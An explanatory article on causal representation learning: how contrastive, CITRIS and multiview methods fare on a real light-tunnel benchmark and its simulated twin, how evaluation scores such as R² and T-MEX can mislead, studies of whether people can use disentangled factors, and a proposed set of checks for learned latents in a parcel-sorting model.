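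CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues, learns from sequences of images, which here came from a process in which the inputs influenced each other over time. For example, the second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At most steps, the computer also reset one input at random, and CITRIS received a label showing which one.

The table gives averages over five runs. The contrastive method's main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). CITRIS assigns a group of coordinates to each factor, so its score measures how well each group predicts its own factor. The last row gives the highest R² for predicting a factor from a group assigned to something else.

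| Method and score | Real tunnel | Simulated twin |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, R² for the assigned factor | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for another factor | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Five independent factors mixed in equal parts would have an MCC of about 0.45, so mixing alone doesn't explain the contrastive method's score. The method either lost much of the information about the factors or stored it in a form that correlation doesn't detect.

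The CITRIS scores are equally poor. Correlated inputs can't explain the 0.62 in the last row, because the researchers computed the scores on extra data with independently drawn inputs. The groups contain some information about the factors, but CITRIS assigned it to the wrong groups.

The multiview method, by Yao and colleagues, uses several recordings of the same moment and keeps what they have in common. For example, the image and the lamp's sensor readings both depend on the three colours, while the image and the first angle sensor share only the first angle. The method recovered the colours fairly well but not the angles. One typical setting from the researchers' search over training settings gave an R² of 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue, but only 0.38 for each angle.

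The failure on the angles is surprising because one of the two recordings is an angle sensor's reading, a single number that is almost a linear function of the true angle. The score averages the results from both recordings, so it would have been near 0.5 if the method had passed that number along and learned nothing from the image.

### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because training doesn't find the solution that the theory describes. The twin helps a builder tell these two causes apart, which matters because better training can't fix a false assumption.

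The evidence suggests that a false assumption explains the contrastive method's poor result on the tunnel. The researchers used the same kind of causal structure and the same interventions in both tests, yet the MCC fell from 0.891 on the twin to 0.285 on the tunnel. They think noise is the reason, because it makes the shifts in the factors that the method relies on harder to detect. However, the comparison does not isolate noise, because the twin also smooths out fine details, including some of the reflections from the polarisers' frames. Adding only realistic noise to the twin's images would be a more direct test.

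For the other two methods, the evidence points more towards failed training. Both did about as badly on the twin as on the tunnel, so noise and fine detail can't be the main cause. CITRIS also allows for noise in its theory. The multiview method's image encoder was able to recover the angles, with an R² of 0.993, when the researchers trained it with labels. The unlabelled objective apparently didn't reward recovering them enough.

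That evidence is not conclusive, because the twin and the tunnel could both violate an assumption nobody has noticed. The researchers could not explain why CITRIS failed. They tried longer training, a different prior, a smaller representation and fixed assignments of coordinates to factors, and none of these improved the result. They left out the part of the original procedure that uses the true factors to choose between models, because a real user wouldn't have those factors.

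More tuning probably would not have made the contrastive method work either. Across 54 combinations of settings, its average score over three runs stayed between 0.18 and 0.36. Gamella and colleagues report that other choices, such as the network's architecture and how the data were prepared, drastically affected some of the methods. They conclude that the field needs reliable implementations at least as much as weaker assumptions.

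### Limits, corrections and later work

The test covers only part of what these methods assume. The lamp and the camera are real, but a computer program set how the five inputs influence each other, so the tunnel can't show whether causal models of that kind fit the world. Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each family, favouring those with available code, and did not test mechanism sparsity, which limits how many factors each action or past factor can affect. They also stress that a method that can't handle the tunnel will probably struggle with harder systems, but one that succeeds might still fail on them.

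Gamella and colleagues have softened their conclusion since publication. In the abstract of the conference version, they wrote that the methods "all fail to recover" the factors. After discussions with members of Francesco Locatello's research group, they issued a revised version with errata and changed the wording in the abstract to "fail to consistently recover". The new wording fits the multiview result better, since that method did recover the colours.

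In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group, including the lead author of the multiview method, also examined how researchers score such tests. Citing the light tunnel paper, they warn that R² measures how well one variable predicts another, not whether a coordinate depends on a single factor. If red light influences green light, a coordinate that contains only red will still predict green.

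A score called T-MEX tests whether a coordinate still varies with a factor when all the other true factors stay fixed, and counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. In one simulation, a coordinate was supposed to depend on factor 1 alone. The researchers compared a well-trained model with a copy they had corrupted by mixing in factors 2 and 3.

| Model | R², factor 1 | R², factor 2 | R², factor 3 | T-MEX |
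|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Corrupted | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

T-MEX detects that the corrupted model's coordinate depends on two factors it should ignore, whereas someone looking for a high score on factor 1 and low scores on the others might prefer that model. The multiview results therefore need careful interpretation. In the comparison that should have kept only the colours, the second angle had an R² of about 0.64. The coordinates may contain that angle, or they may predict it only because the researchers' causal model linked it to the colours. The low scores for the angles in the other comparisons are easier to interpret, since links between the inputs can't explain a failure to predict a factor that the method was supposed to keep.

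T-MEX can judge a model only with examples in which the true factors are known. But Yao and colleagues found it useful on real videos of ants in which people had labelled grooming. Among models that classified grooming with over 80% accuracy, those that failed the T-MEX test gave more biased estimates of how exposure to a pathogen affected grooming.

*CIDER-FM* (2026) later used the same tunnel recordings to predict how the red light affects one of the sensors, but its model received the colour settings as inputs and didn't have to discover them from images.

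Another response is to settle for a weaker guarantee. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, argue that existing guarantees rest on assumptions that may each be reasonable but rarely all hold together. For example, each experiment must change exactly one factor and cut it off from its causes, and the builder must know the number of factors. Their theorem allows an experiment to change several unknown factors at once, but it guarantees only that the factors changed by the experiments can be separated, as a group, from all the others. It also requires that no factor outside the group directly influence one inside it, and that the experiments differ enough from each other.

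In the light tunnel, experiments that changed only the polarisers could then separate the two angles from the colours, as long as the colours didn't influence the angles, but might still leave the two angles mixed with each other. Acartürk and colleagues report that the approach kept much of the relevant information when they applied it to images of a simulated robot.

### Can people use the factors?

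Recovering the true factors doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested people's understanding by giving them control of a decoder. Each participant saw a target picture, a second picture, and one slider for each latent coordinate. Moving a slider changed the second picture immediately, and the participant tried to make it match the target. Someone who understands what each slider does should be able to set them one after another, without the trial and error that others would need.

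The researchers used two datasets with five known factors each: dSprites, the white shapes on black, and Sinelines, curves that each add a wave to a straight line. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online worked with three decoders in random order and tried five puzzles with each. The sliders controlled the true factors in one decoder, the code of a VAE in another, and the code of an ordinary autoencoder in the third. A puzzle counted as solved when the pictures agreed by at least 90%, and participants could skip it after 30 seconds.

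| Data | Sliders control | DCI disentanglement | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder code | 0.14 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE code | 0.40 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder code | 0.21 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE code | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |

People solved more puzzles when the factors were better separated, but models with the same disentanglement score could be quite different to use. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the difficulty of the VAE at 4.1 for Sinelines, about the same as for the true factors. For dSprites, they rated the VAE at 6.2 and the true factors at 4.2. Two sliders in the dSprites model moved the shape diagonally, which one participant found confusing. A predictor needs only an extra weight to handle a mixture like this, but the mixture can make the model hard for a person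 to control.

Nobody knows the true factors for handwritten digits, so the researchers compared five methods by testing each with 15 new participants. People solved 38% of the puzzles with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, and 62% with β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between coordinates. They solved 73% with a version of β-TCVAE that had also learned from digit labels. One control in that version selected the digit, so some of its advantage came from giving people a concept they already had.

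The researchers excluded participants who solved none of the digit puzzles. With ten coordinates, 42% of the participants using the autoencoder and 88% of those using the model with labels remained after this and the other exclusions. The success rates were 35% for the autoencoder and 71% for the model with labels, but the autoencoder's rate comes from the people who did best with it, so the true gap was probably larger than 36 percentage points.

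Interviews with ten students supported the quantitative results. None found the autoencoder comprehensible, and all found the model with labels easier to understand. When a model made no sense to them, they tended to move one slider at a time while watching the matching score. Understanding fell as the number of sliders grew. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their understanding of the model with labels at 3.6 with five coordinates and 2.4 with ten.

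A simpler test gave misleading results. Participants saw example pictures for one coordinate and judged whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. The autoencoder's examples were so alike that people could match them by eye, while some true factors were ambiguous because a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one. Several participants said they answered without trying to understand the coordinate.

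These experiments are good evidence that separated factors help people control a generator. They don't test sparsity, since a puzzle could require every slider, and they don't test whether people can predict a classifier's decisions. Ross and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a hundred coordinates would overwhelm anyone unless only a few mattered at a time, which would be a reason to use sparse models.

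### A test procedure when nobody knows the factors

Suppose a model uses images from a camera above a conveyor belt to decide which parcels to reject, and its predictor uses three of 20 learned latents. Nobody has a list of the true factors, but a builder can still run five checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

The builder should first retrain the whole model with at least five random seeds, match the latents between runs on new images, and compare which latents the predictor uses in each run. If the rejection rule depends on different latents each time, nobody should treat any one version as an account of what makes a parcel bad. This check would have revealed the contrastive method's failure on the real tunnel, where five runs produced very different causal graphs. Sparse autoencoders often fail it too. Passing it proves little, though, since all five runs of the contrastive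 method on the simulated twin had exactly two errors in the graph.

The next check is a traversal, in which one latent changes and the others stay fixed. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) does this for rendered images by switching on one latent at a time and mapping which pixels change. The builder should repeat the change from many starting images and keep the values within the range that occurs in the data. A traversal shows what the latent does in the decoder, but it can't show that anything in the warehouse varies in the same way. It also doesn't test the predictor, because changing a latent with a weight of zero leaves the prediction the same by construction.

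Unwanted changes are easier to miss than intended ones, so the builder needs to measure them. Steering experiments by Mueller and colleagues showed how large the side effects of apparently specific units can be. People or separately trained classifiers can rate each decoded picture for size, tilt, colour and lighting without knowing which latent has changed, but this finds only the side effects that somebody thought to rate.

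If the builder has access to the real system, it is better to change something physical and measure how the latents change. The builder can photograph a parcel ten times without changing anything, then dim the lamp and photograph it ten more times. The first ten photographs show how much each latent varies by chance. If that variation is about 0.05, and dimming the lamp moves one latent by 0.8 and another by 0.3, the lamp affects both. This test can reveal that the rejection rule depends on the lighting even when the decoded pictures look clean. However, some factors can't be changed alone, since a heavier parcel, for example, may also sag.

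Unusual combinations of factors are the best test for latents that mix two correlated factors. Suppose that size and tilt each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, and that the predictor estimates size from a latent equal to size + tilt. The best weight is 0.5, and the estimate explains 95% of the variation in size. If the builder then collects parcels whose size and tilt are independent, the same rule explains only 50%. If larger parcels tend to have a smaller tilt, with a correlation of −0.9, it explains 5%. A latent that contained only size would do equally well on all three sets.

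The builder should therefore keep some combinations out of training and test the model on them. If accuracy drops, the latent may mix the factors, or the encoder may handle unfamiliar images badly even though its latents were separate on familiar ones. To help tell which, the builder can fit a new predictor on all 20 latents, using some of the unusual parcels as examples. If the new predictor predicts size well, the encoder has kept the information, and mixing is the more likely problem. Passing the original test is evidence only about the combinations that the builder tried.

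The last check is to ask the people who will use the model to predict what it will do. They see the three latents, with examples of what each one changes, and then guess whether the model will accept or reject new parcels. They should also guess what the model would do if one property of a parcel changed. The test must include parcels that the model gets wrong, because otherwise people can do well by judging the parcels themselves and ignoring the explanation.

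A second group should see the same model described in rotated latents, with the predictor's weights adjusted to match. The decisions are the same, so any difference between the groups comes from the description. The rotated description will usually need all 20 latents, so the comparison tests separation and sparsity together. To test sparsity alone, a third group could work with a similarly accurate model that uses all 20 original latents.

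The digit experiment of Ross and colleagues gives an idea of how many people this takes. Their best and worst five-coordinate models differed by 35 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 24 points among participants. If the results here vary as much, about 30 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 17.5 points, half of theirs, at the usual 5% significance level. The participants should also resemble the eventual users, since warehouse staff may recognise a damaged corner where a computer science student sees only a change in shape. Even if participants predict the model's decisions well, the latents may not be the true causes of damage, since people can also learn to predict a model that relies on the wrong things.
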